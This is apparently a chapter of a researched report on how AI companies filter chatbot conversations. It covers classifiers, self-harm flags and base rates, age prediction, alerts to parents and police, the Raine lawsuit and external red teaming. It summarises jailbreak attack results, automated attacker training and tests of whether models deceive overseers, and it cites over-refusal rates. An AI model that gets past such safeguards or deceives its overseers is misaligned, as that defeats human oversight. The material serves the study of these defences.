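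For suicide and self-harm, Anthropic uses a filter that shows a banner without changing the answer. A small model scans conversations on Claude.ai for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. Novelists will therefore see the banner, but it may also reach people who describe their own situation as a story. The banner offers ways to chat with a trained person, call a helpline or find local services, which ThroughLine supplies for more than 170 countries.

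Anthropic has since added a link to a safety plan, a short personal guide to warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Users can write one on the website of the nonprofit Koko in about five minutes, without an account. Anthropic sends nothing from the conversation to Koko or the helplines, and ignoring the banner does not affect the user's account. After the banner appears, it does not return for about two hours. This avoids pestering people, but if someone's situation gets worse in that time, only Claude's own replies can mention help again. Anthropic has described what the classifier looks for, but neither its announcement nor its help page gives the classifier's recall or false positive rate.

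### Building a filter from a written rule

Sharma and colleagues started with a constitution, a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden content. (Anthropic uses the same word for its separate document on Claude's character.) *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's shorter account, gives the example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but forbid those for mustard gas.

A language model that lacks the usual safety training then writes questions across all the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers remove accidental refusals and vary the examples through translation, paraphrase and other changes of style. They also add harmless questions from contractors. Finally, they train the filter to predict each example's label. The list of allowed content is as important as the list of forbidden content, because without it the filter might learn to treat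 any mention of chemistry as suspicious.

The trained filter produces a score, and the company chooses the score at which it acts. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output filters and kept the one that caught the most attacks while staying within limits on false positives. One limit allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra false positives on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

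Their first prototype, built without such limits, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic because the team had prioritised catching attacks. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but it covered only chemical weapons, so comparing the two overstates the improvement. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. That is still a large improvement, but the rate is several times higher than the figure Anthropic usually quotes.

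Anthropic now deliberately sets some filters to block requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". If someone gets slightly past the filter, the answer is likely to fall within this margin and do little damage. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked that technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but Anthropic did not say by how much.

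Moving a filter's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Rewriting the rules and retraining the filter can reduce one without increasing the other, because the filter may learn to separate cases it used to confuse. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the constitution for Fable 5's biology filter with advice from inside and outside experts, spelling out many harmless uses, and retrained the filter. In its tests, switches to the weaker model on biology requests fell by about 85%. The company said the new filter still generally caught harmful and ambiguous research requests, but it published no recall figure, so outsiders can't tell whether the new filter misses dangerous requests more often than the old one did.

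### Fixed categories and policies read at run time

Many filters have their categories built in. Meta's Llama Guard 4, one of the filters discussed in *CourtGuard* (2026), works from a list of policy categories. OpenAI offers developers fixed-category classifiers through its Moderation API. To make such a classifier, people collect thousands of examples and label them as safe or unsafe under a policy. The classifier learns to imitate the labels without receiving the policy itself, so changing the policy means labelling new examples and training it again.

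OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that each take a written policy and a text to judge, then produce a decision along with their reasoning. A developer can change the filter by changing the policy. For example, if a company decides that its chatbot may no longer use romantic language with teenagers, its staff could add a paragraph to the policy, test it that afternoon and reword it if it catches too much. Making the same change to a fixed-category filter might require thousands of new examples. Anyone can download the models, and the policy doesn't have to concern safety. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could use them to find posts about cheating.

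This flexibility reduces accuracy and requires more computing. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model scored 46.3% on a test that applied several policies to each text at once. OpenAI's internal version, Safety Reasoner, scored 52.2%, and its much larger general model, GPT-5 Thinking, scored 43.2%. These scores are low partly because a model received credit only if it judged a text correctly under every policy. A filter that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies, with unrelated mistakes, would get all ten right only 48% of the time.

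OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, particularly on complex risks. Its published comparison did not include such a classifier, so the size of the gap is unknown. The reasoning that the gpt-oss-safeguard models produce can also include made-up content, including rules that are not in the policy they received.

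*Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) also supports using both kinds of filter. It found that filters trained to reason did 3–4% better than non-reasoning ones on tests with custom policies. It suggests turning reasoning off when the categories stay the same, because reasoning helps most with new or altered rules.

To detect self-harm content, OpenAI first uses a small, fast classifier with high recall to pick out anything that might be relevant. Safety Reasoner then compares the model's output with a detailed taxonomy to determine how ChatGPT should respond. In some cases Safety Reasoner runs in the background, so the user gets an answer without delay and OpenAI can intervene afterwards. Even with this filtering, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing in some of OpenAI's recent launches.

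### What Anthropic's filters achieved

Anthropic developed Constitutional Classifiers to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a chatbot's guardrails. It was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field. The 2025 version used an input filter and an output filter. Anthropic tested it with 10,000 synthetic attacks, many based on known methods, and 86% succeeded without the filters, compared with 4.4% with them. The filters increased the amount of computing needed by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues noted that the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, which an average over all users does not show.

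In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours over a week attacking the filters. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants eventually did, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had made the task easier than a real attack by telling participants whether each answer was detailed enough to count and by leaving the filters unchanged all week.

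The 2026 version begins with a linear probe. As the main model processes text, it computes internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. This takes almost no extra computation, because the main model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not trigger it. They also adjusted the training so that the probe was not penalised for rating the harmless opening of a harmful answer as harmless.

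If the probe's score is high enough, a larger exchange filter also checks the conversation, and the final score combines both scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's. Only about 5.5% of traffic reached this second stage during a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, counting a vulnerability as high-risk if one attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

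| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output filters | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange filter | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and well supported. The evidence on refusals is less impressive than Anthropic's summary suggests. Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, but that drop is measured from the 0.38% rate from 2025. In the table, the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the reduction is about a third. The final design also refused slightly more than the two designs before it.

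The security results are based on very few discovered vulnerabilities. Testers made 198,000 attempts on the final design and found one high-risk vulnerability. At the older design's rate, they would have found three or four, so the result is encouraging but may be partly luck. The tests of the two designs also differed in their questions, their rewards and the models being protected. Determined testers still find gaps in filters like these, and Anthropic concedes that no model is likely to ever be fully resistant.

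These results all concern weapons, where the filter looks for dangerous information. A self-harm filter often has to judge a person's state of mind from a few ambiguous sentences, and the table has no results on how well a filter can do that.

### Why most flags can be wrong

The accuracy of a self-harm filter's flags depends heavily on how many users are at risk. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for three kinds of sensitive conversation.

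| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the first row, the figure for users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes suicidal thoughts and indirect signs. The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. OpenAI warned that the estimates could change materially as its methods improved. If its method wrongly flagged one in a thousand users without such signs, those errors would amount to about 0.1% of users, which is most of the reported 0.15%. The announcement does not explain whether or how OpenAI corrected for this.

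Precision, the share of flags that are right, follows from three numbers. Call the share of users at risk (the base rate) *b*, the recall *r* and the false positive rate *f*. Among *N* users, *N* × *b* are at risk, and the filter correctly flags *N* × *b* × *r* of them. The other *N* × (1 − *b*) users are not at risk, and the filter wrongly flags *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags removes *N*:

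precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose a chatbot has 1 billion weekly users, 0.15% of them are at risk, and its filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The 0.15% is OpenAI's estimate, and the other numbers are assumptions chosen to represent a good filter and keep the arithmetic simple.

| | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
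| At-risk users flagged | 1.35 million | 1.35 million |
| At-risk users missed | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Other users flagged | about 10 million | about 1 million |
| Precision | about 12% | about 57% |

With a false positive rate of 1%, the filter correctly clears 99% of people who are not at risk, but about seven in eight of its flags are wrong. Finding every person at risk would raise the share of flags that are correct to only 13%, because so few people are at risk. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would help much more, although more than two in five flags would still be wrong. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

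A false positive rate of 1% per week is also harder to achieve than it sounds. If a filter scores every message separately and someone sends 50 harmless messages a week, it can wrongly flag only about one in 5,000 to keep that person's weekly chance of a false alarm at 1%. False alarms also won't be spread evenly. A nurse, a crime writer or a recently bereaved person will probably get far more of them than someone who uses the chatbot for spreadsheets.

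Ten million unnecessary banners in a week may be acceptable, but a company needs a further check before it alerts parents or the police.

### When a second layer helps

A second filter can supply that check. Suppose the company passes all 11.3 million flagged users in the example to another filter, again with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and acts only if both flag a user. If the filters' errors are independent, the second one confirms 1.2 million of the people at risk and wrongly confirms about 100,000 of the others. Precision rises from 12% to 92%, but the number of at-risk people the system misses also rises, from 150,000 to 285,000.

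Independence means that a mistake by the first filter doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the second. That is unlikely if both filters look for similar things. The chapter about suicide that the first filter wrongly flagged may well be wrongly flagged by the second. If the second filter wrongly confirmed half of the first one's false alarms instead of 1%, precision would be only about 20%.

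The same problem arises when either layer can stop a harmful answer on its own. The chance that both miss it is the first layer's miss rate multiplied by the second layer's miss rate *on the cases the first has missed*. Suppose each layer misses 100 of 1,000 risky messages. If their errors are independent, the second layer misses 10 of the 100 that got past the first, so the combined miss rate is 10% × 10%, or 1%. But the 100 that the first layer misses are probably the difficult ones, such as a message from a man who says only that he does not want to be here any more. If the second layer misses 60 of those, the combined miss rate is 6%. If it misses all 100, the combined rate is 10%, the same as with the first layer alone.

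Sharma and colleagues measured how layers performed together, using a sample of prompts from their human testers. About 16% of attacks succeeded against a model with no safety training, and 14% after training. Adding an input filter cut this to 2%, and adding an output filter stopped about three-quarters of the remaining attacks, leaving 0.5%. Testing the layers together gives better evidence than multiplying their separate miss rates, because it includes any overlap in their errors. The starting rate was low, probably because testers had reworded their questions so much to avoid the safeguards that many answers were no longer very harmful.

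Cunningham and colleagues found that, on a set of attacks, their probe's scores were less closely correlated with an external filter's scores than two external filters' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with an external filter also stopped more attacks than combining the two external filters. The probe was trained on similar examples, but it read the main model's activations instead of the text, which seems to have given it somewhat different weaknesses.

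OpenAI uses taxonomies to train ChatGPT, and Safety Reasoner also checks self-harm answers against a taxonomy. If the company's experts overlook a way that people express suicidal intent, both the model and the filter could miss it. A human reviewer might recognise it, but OpenAI's reviewers for Trusted Contact read only the conversations that the software has flagged.

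## Age prediction, alerts to other people and human review

When a filter flags a conversation, OpenAI's response depends on whose account it is. A 15-year-old should get stricter answers than an adult, and an alert about that teenager may go to a parent. OpenAI therefore estimates users' ages, asks some of them whom it may contact, and has staff read flagged conversations before it contacts anyone.

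### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

A teenager can enter a false date of birth, so OpenAI doesn't rely on the stated age alone. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18, using the stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the user talks about. Each signal is weak on its own. Someone who asks about algebra every weekday at five o'clock could be a pupil, a parent or a tutor.

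The age estimate can change, so a person may be moved to ChatGPT for Teens after using the adult version for a year. They keep their account and receive an email and a prompt to verify their age. When OpenAI is unsure or has incomplete information, it applies the teen protections.

Those protections reduce exposure to graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, dangerous viral challenges, material that promotes unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. The account also shows no advertisements.

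An adult who disagrees with the estimate can appeal through the account settings and verify their age with an outside company called Persona. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie or a government ID, and in Italy it may ask for both. OpenAI says that it receives only a date of birth or an age estimate, never the selfie or the ID, and that Persona deletes the images within seven days. After a successful check, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account, so adults can use verification to opt out if their account is eligible for it.

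Anthropic restricts Claude to adults, so it does not have to design a version for teenagers. But the rule alone does not identify which users are underage, and a 15-year-old who gets past it will use a product built for adults.

### What a 12% error rate would mean

*OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, an article in The Decoder, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's age prediction system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder also reported that the company has about 100 million users under 18 each week. At that rate, the system would misclassify about 12 million of them.

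The real number of unprotected teenagers could be quite different. The 12% figure applied "at times", and OpenAI may have improved the system since. OpenAI also applies teen protections to anyone who says they are under 18 at sign-up, so if the 12% refers only to the model's guesses, some of the 12 million would still get the teen version.

The error rate mattered especially because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" with erotic text chats, which its own advisory council opposed. Even a fraction of 12 million would have been a lot of children with access to it. In early March 2026, OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely, citing technical challenges as one reason.

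The system also mistakes some adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults were stuck in the teen version and that users worried about the privacy they would give up to get out. The number of adults affected is unknown, but even a low error rate would affect many people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If 100 million are minors, roughly 800 million are adults. The table uses three invented error rates for adults and assumes that the system correctly places 88 million minors in the teen version.

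| Adults wrongly judged under 18 | Number of adults affected | Adults as a share of everyone judged under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 million | 8% |
| 5% | 40 million | 31% |
| 10% | 80 million | 48% |

Because minors are a fairly large share of users, age prediction can be right about most of the people it flags, even at error rates that would make most of a suicide filter's flags wrong. OpenAI can also treat users as minors when in doubt, since an adult can reverse the mistake with a selfie. But the appeals process doesn't correct the opposite error, because a teenager placed in the adult version will often have no wish to appeal.

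When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Engadget that the company had not published the false positive and false negative rates of its age prediction system (*Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*). OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that age prediction is "not perfect" but gives no rates there either.

### From a flag to a message

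OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025) said that parents would be able to link their account with that of a teenager aged 13 or over by sending an email invitation. They could then switch off features such as memory and receive a notification when the system detects that the teenager is in acute distress. OpenAI later also listed quiet hours, when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT. Parents cannot read the conversations.

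Trusted Contact extended alerts to adult users in May 2026. The user nominates one adult, who must accept the invitation within a week or the feature stays inactive. Either person can end the arrangement at any time. If reviewers decide to send an alert, it goes by email, text message or ChatGPT notification, with a link to expert advice on handling sensitive conversations.

| | Parental alert | Trusted Contact |
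|---|---|---|
| Setting it up | Parent and teenager link their accounts | User nominates an adult, who must accept |
| Trigger | Signs of acute distress and, since August 2026, unsafe conversations about eating disorders | Talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern |
| Human check | Full-time OpenAI employees | A small team of specially trained people |
| Time target | Parent notified within an hour of the prompt | Review finished in under an hour |
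| Access to the conversation | None through parental controls | None, only the general reason for concern |

Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Engadget that the company aims to notify parents within an hour of the teenager's message, including the time for detection, review and sending. For Trusted Contact, OpenAI's target covers only the review. When Common Sense Media tested parental alerts in November 2025, those that arrived took much longer than an hour, from 24 hours to more than 48.

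Whether reviewers can realistically meet the one-hour target depends on how many conversations reach them. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million weekly users, that would be 1.35 million people a week. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, OpenAI would need about 2,800 reviewers working 40-hour weeks. If only 1% of those users had someone for OpenAI to notify, about 28 reviewers would be enough. The five minutes and the 1% are invented for illustration, and false alarms would add to the work. A small team can meet the target partly because most users have not set up an alert, and the work will grow if more people use the features.

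Josh Golin of Fairplay, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, doubted that OpenAI had hired enough people to review every troubling chat thoroughly. He wanted to know how many chats it flags and reviews each day, how many reviewers it has, and how long they spend on each chat. These figures would be useful because a reviewer under pressure to decide quickly may accept the software's flag without checking it properly. Torney added that teenagers in different countries talk about distress differently, so reviewers need to know something about the culture as well as the language.

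Golin also said that most parents don't use oversight tools, partly because companies make them hard to find. Age prediction can place a teenager in the teen version automatically, but OpenAI can't alert a parent unless the family has linked its accounts.

Sending an alert also means an OpenAI employee reads something the user may have told nobody else. Leaving the details out of the alert protects the user's privacy but gives the recipient little information. The sister of the man who lost his job would have to ask him whether he meant tonight or a bad month several years ago.

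With adults, OpenAI can get consent before alerting anyone. Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, praised letting users choose a trusted person in advance while keeping their autonomy. But users can also remove the contact when they most need one. With teenagers, the parents might be the people the user is afraid of, and some teenagers will probably stop confiding in ChatGPT if they expect a parent to hear about it.

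Alerts may still be worthwhile despite that drawback. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who studies eating disorders at Washington University in St. Louis, supports them because one of the most effective treatments for adolescents relies on the family. She acknowledged that some parents are unhelpful or contribute to the problem. Golin thought OpenAI should have tried the alerts on a smaller group first, to find out whether they flagged the right conversations and improved teenagers' lives. The effect on teenagers' lives matters more, and even an accurate alert could fail to help if the parent responds badly.

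### When OpenAI tells the police

The police differ from other recipients of alerts because nobody chooses them in advance and they can search a house or detain someone. OpenAI's policy has been to refer cases to the police only when they involve threats to other people. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quotes the standard the company applied as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others."

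In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. An automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers. They banned it for breaking the usage policies but did not refer it to the police, because they did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral then required.

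The ban didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who open new accounts, but the company discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public. It then shared that account with the police.

The software had found the first account, and people had reviewed it. O'Leary did not disclose what the user had written, so her letter does not show whether the reviewers misjudged the case or correctly applied a threshold that was too high. It is also unclear whether a referral would have prevented the shooting.

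OpenAI has since lowered the threshold. O'Leary wrote that the criteria now cover users who may pose a risk of imminent violence even if they never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. She said OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria if it discovered the account today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks on the automated systems' thresholds.

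O'Leary said OpenAI had worked with experts on the criteria "several months ago", which could mean that the new rule was in place before the shooting. If so, OpenAI had a banned account on file that met its new standard but had not gone back to check it. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect, a day after OpenAI had left similar questions unanswered.

Solomon later said that OpenAI would review previously flagged cases under the new standard and report those that met it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reported that a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this. The minister had already asked for more clarity about the promised changes, and Global News' *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI’s changes after Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reported that he was not ruling out legislation.

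Geist, a law professor, argued for greater transparency rather than for reporting far more people. A lower threshold for reporting could lead companies to refer many harmless people to the police. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of them belong to people who will go on to attack someone. If it refers half of the accounts and includes four of the five attackers, the police will receive 4,996 reports about people who would have hurt nobody. Some of those people will be writing fiction or venting about a boss, and others will be in distress themselves. The police might also struggle to identify the four attackers.

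Four prevented attacks could justify a lot of unnecessary police work, but the public can't judge whether they do without knowing how many accounts OpenAI refers to the police and what the police find. O'Leary committed the company to working on transparency about these reports but didn't say what it would publish.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image Adam sent, and flagged 377 messages for self-harm.

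| Alleged confidence that the message concerned self-harm | Flagged messages |
|---|---|
| 50% or lower | 196 |
| Above 50%, up to 90% | 158 |
| Above 90% | 23 |
| Total | 377 |

The Raines say the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and that ChatGPT's memory had recorded Adam's age. They allege that OpenAI's systems still never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT would refuse a request for the full text of a copyrighted book.

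If these figures are right, the fear of false alarms can't fully explain why nothing happened. One flagged message might be a song lyric, but 23 messages from the same 16-year-old scored above 90%. OpenAI had not yet introduced parental controls or Trusted Contact, so a reviewer who read the conversations could not have used either to alert his family.

The Raines also allege in their complaint that the last image Adam uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk, even though months of conversations made its meaning clear. A classifier that scores each item separately can miss a risk that is obvious from the conversation history.

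The parents also blame OpenAI's written rules. They allege that in May 2024, days before it launched GPT-4o, the company replaced an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm with one that told the model not to "change or quit the conversation." They say it did this to keep users engaged. Continuing the conversation may well be better for someone in crisis than a refusal, but OpenAI could have let the chatbot keep responding while a person at the company contacted someone who could help.

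OpenAI denies responsibility. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also said he had told the chatbot about significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that began several years before he first used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, according to OpenAI, he had told ChatGPT that he repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted.

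These points concern the cause of his death, which is harder to establish than what the software detected. They do less to answer the allegation that OpenAI failed to act. If OpenAI's count is right, ChatGPT responded to signs of risk by suggesting help more than 100 times, and his parents say nobody stepped in. It could still have given dangerous answers in between. OpenAI says the complaint relies on selected excerpts, and The Decoder reported that the company had submitted the full transcripts to the court under seal, so the public can't check how representative either side's examples are.

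In February 2026, OpenAI said the court had combined a number of mental health cases about ChatGPT into one California proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still waiting to learn whether the company could be held legally responsible.

LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reported his parents' allegation that on 30 March 2026 he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life. He died 23 days later. His parents say ChatGPT never warned them, even though it had information about his age. OpenAI had introduced parental alerts about six months earlier. If the family had linked their accounts, either the software missed his message or the review process failed. If they had not, the alert system may have worked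 as OpenAI designed it.

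## Red teaming by outside experts

Companies can ask outsiders to provoke dangerous failures in their chatbots, to find them before users do. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe how OpenAI has done this since 2022. They give four reasons for red teaming: it uncovers new risks, finds ways past existing safeguards, brings in knowledge of particular fields and cultures, and reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest. Whether it reduces those conflicts depends on the terms the testers work under, which the company largely sets.

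### The four choices in a campaign

OpenAI calls each red-teaming project a campaign, which tests one model, product or issue within a defined scope. To choose whom to recruit, OpenAI's staff first decide which risks to prioritise by asking what could go wrong, for whom, and who would cause it. They then recruit people with relevant expertise, who can refine or broaden the list of risks. For GPT-4, the priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's ability to act autonomously and seek power. For DALL-E 3, which generates images, they were misinformation and bias.

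The starting list matters because testers will mostly examine the areas the company points them to. For violence and self-harm, the white paper's sample question is whether the model refuses to give answers that support violence or enable self-harm. A tester who asked only that would have judged the curt refusal that Saltz and Leibowicz criticised acceptable. But the question is only an example, and Ahmad and colleagues want testers to help shape such questions.

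In August 2022, about seven months before GPT-4's release, OpenAI began recruiting experts to test it, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The author compiled it from public information with research help from an AI model and spot-checked it. The testers discovered that GPT-4 could encode text and decode it. OpenAI then built tests of whether one model could decode text that another had encoded.

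Later in 2023, OpenAI invited applications for a standing Red Teaming Network, so that it could call on the same pool of people throughout a model's development. It sought specialists in fields from chemistry and law to child safety and linguistics, preferred people without conflicts of interest, and did not require experience with AI. Members could give as little as five hours a year. This small commitment allows a company to consult many kinds of expert, but five hours is too little time to test many of the long conversations in which safety training becomes less effective.

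The second choice is which version of the model the testers get. Ahmad and colleagues compare four.

| Version | What testers can examine | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased, without safeguards | What the model can do before safety work | Behaves differently from the finished product |
| Unreleased, with some safeguards | Whether the model's own refusals hold | Still differs from the finished product |
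| Unreleased, with model and product safeguards | Whether some of the filters hold too | May lack live monitoring and enforcement |
| Released product | Everything a user meets, including enforcement | Users already have access |

A red-teaming campaign may test several versions of a model. Testers of GPT-4o worked with successive snapshots from early March to late June 2024. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May, so part of the testing took place after it was public.

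Next, OpenAI decides what to tell the testers and how they will access the model. In an open-ended campaign, testers explore as they like, while in a structured one, OpenAI specifies the subjects, threats and report format. Some testers use an API, which lets their own software send prompts automatically. Others use the consumer app or a feedback platform that can display several answers side by side. The interface affects which faults testers can notice. For example, someone using the API to test ChatGPT's response to suicidal users could not notice that a helpline message was missing, because the message is part of the app.

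Finally, OpenAI uses the reports to create tests and make changes. Testers usually record the conversation, the type of problem, and how serious they think it is and why. Staff then decide whether an existing rule covers the example and whether the model's answer broke it. If no rule applies, they can write one or change the behaviour they want from the model. Testers and staff may disagree about what is acceptable, and the company makes the final decision.

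Suppose a school counsellor finds that a chatbot misses a teenager's hint about self-harm when it comes in the middle of a homework question. The company can have a model write a hundred variations of that conversation, run them on every new version, and grade the answers automatically. OpenAI did something similar with DALL-E 3 after testers found gaps in its handling of sexual, self-harm and misleading images. GPT-4 generated more prompts from the testers' originals, and a classifier checked whether the system refused or adequately rewrote each request. Such tests are easy to repeat, but a later model could pass all hundred and still miss the same hint in a chat about football.

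Developers can also change a product in response to what testers find. Testers of DALL-E 2 found a way to obtain sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release. Testers of GPT-4o found that it sometimes imitated the user's own voice, and OpenAI added protections against this and tests for it.

Companies also automate some attacks. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes training one model to attack another, with one reward for succeeding and a second for differing from earlier attacks. Without the second reward, automated attackers tend to repeat tricks that already work. Automated attackers can produce far more examples than people can, but OpenAI still uses outside experts to find problems that have no reliable test.

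### Other work OpenAI asks of outsiders

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) separates red teaming from three other kinds of outside work. In an independent evaluation, an organisation uses its own methods to answer a question about the model. Before the release of GPT-5, for example, outside groups examined whether it could plan laboratory work, carry out cyberattacks or deceive the people overseeing it.

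In a methodology review, outsiders check the company's experiments instead of running their own. OpenAI used one for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and alter. It had trained gpt-oss to be dangerous to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Few outside organisations had the resources to repeat that work, so OpenAI asked reviewers to criticise its method and results. It changed the experiment in response, and it recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others, which makes the reviewers' influence unusually easy to trace.

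The third kind is structured questioning by subject experts, which OpenAI calls "probing". For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biology experts tried their own scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, one trained to answer even harmful requests. They then rated how helpful its answers would be to an expert like themselves and to a novice. These ratings are informed estimates, since no novice took part.

A red teamer who gets past a filter shows that the filter can fail. The biology experts, however, worked with a model that didn't refuse requests, so their ratings don't show whether the safeguards work.

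### Anthropic, Google and bug bounties

In its policy testing, Anthropic uses outside specialists to examine its rules as well as its model. This testing led to its 2024 election banner, and also covers terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health. A bad answer to a test prompt may mean that Claude broke a rule or that the rule was inadequate. Anthropic uses the findings to change its policies, training and detection systems. In its description of the testing, Anthropic doesn't say how many specialists take part, how long they work or what they earn.

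A bug bounty such as Anthropic's lets a company benefit from people it would not have thought to recruit, and pay only those who find something. In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes on the competition site Kaggle for new vulnerabilities in its gpt-oss models. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, praised the open invitation but pointed out that it did not emphasise familiar harms, such as attachments to chatbots that end in tragedy. It was also unclear which vulnerabilities OpenAI already knew about and whether it had fixed them. A bounty that rewards only new vulnerabilities gives people no reason to report another example of a chatbot flattering a lonely user, even if that fault harms more people than an ingenious jailbreak.

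Google gave outside groups "black-box" access to a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks in early 2024, according to the technical report that miclchen quotes. Black-box testers can send prompts and read answers but can't inspect the system's workings. Such testing is realistic because most attackers have the same access, but testers can't easily tell how close a failed attack came to succeeding. The groups also used an API version of the model, so their results don't cover everything in the Gemini app.

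### The UK institute's access to OpenAI's safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, got a much closer look at OpenAI's systems. In May 2025, it began testing the safeguards against biological misuse, including those in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the institute received:

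- prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI had not released
- helpful-only versions of the models
- OpenAI's internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations

OpenAI also switched off some safeguards so that the institute could test others separately, and disabled the system that bans accounts.

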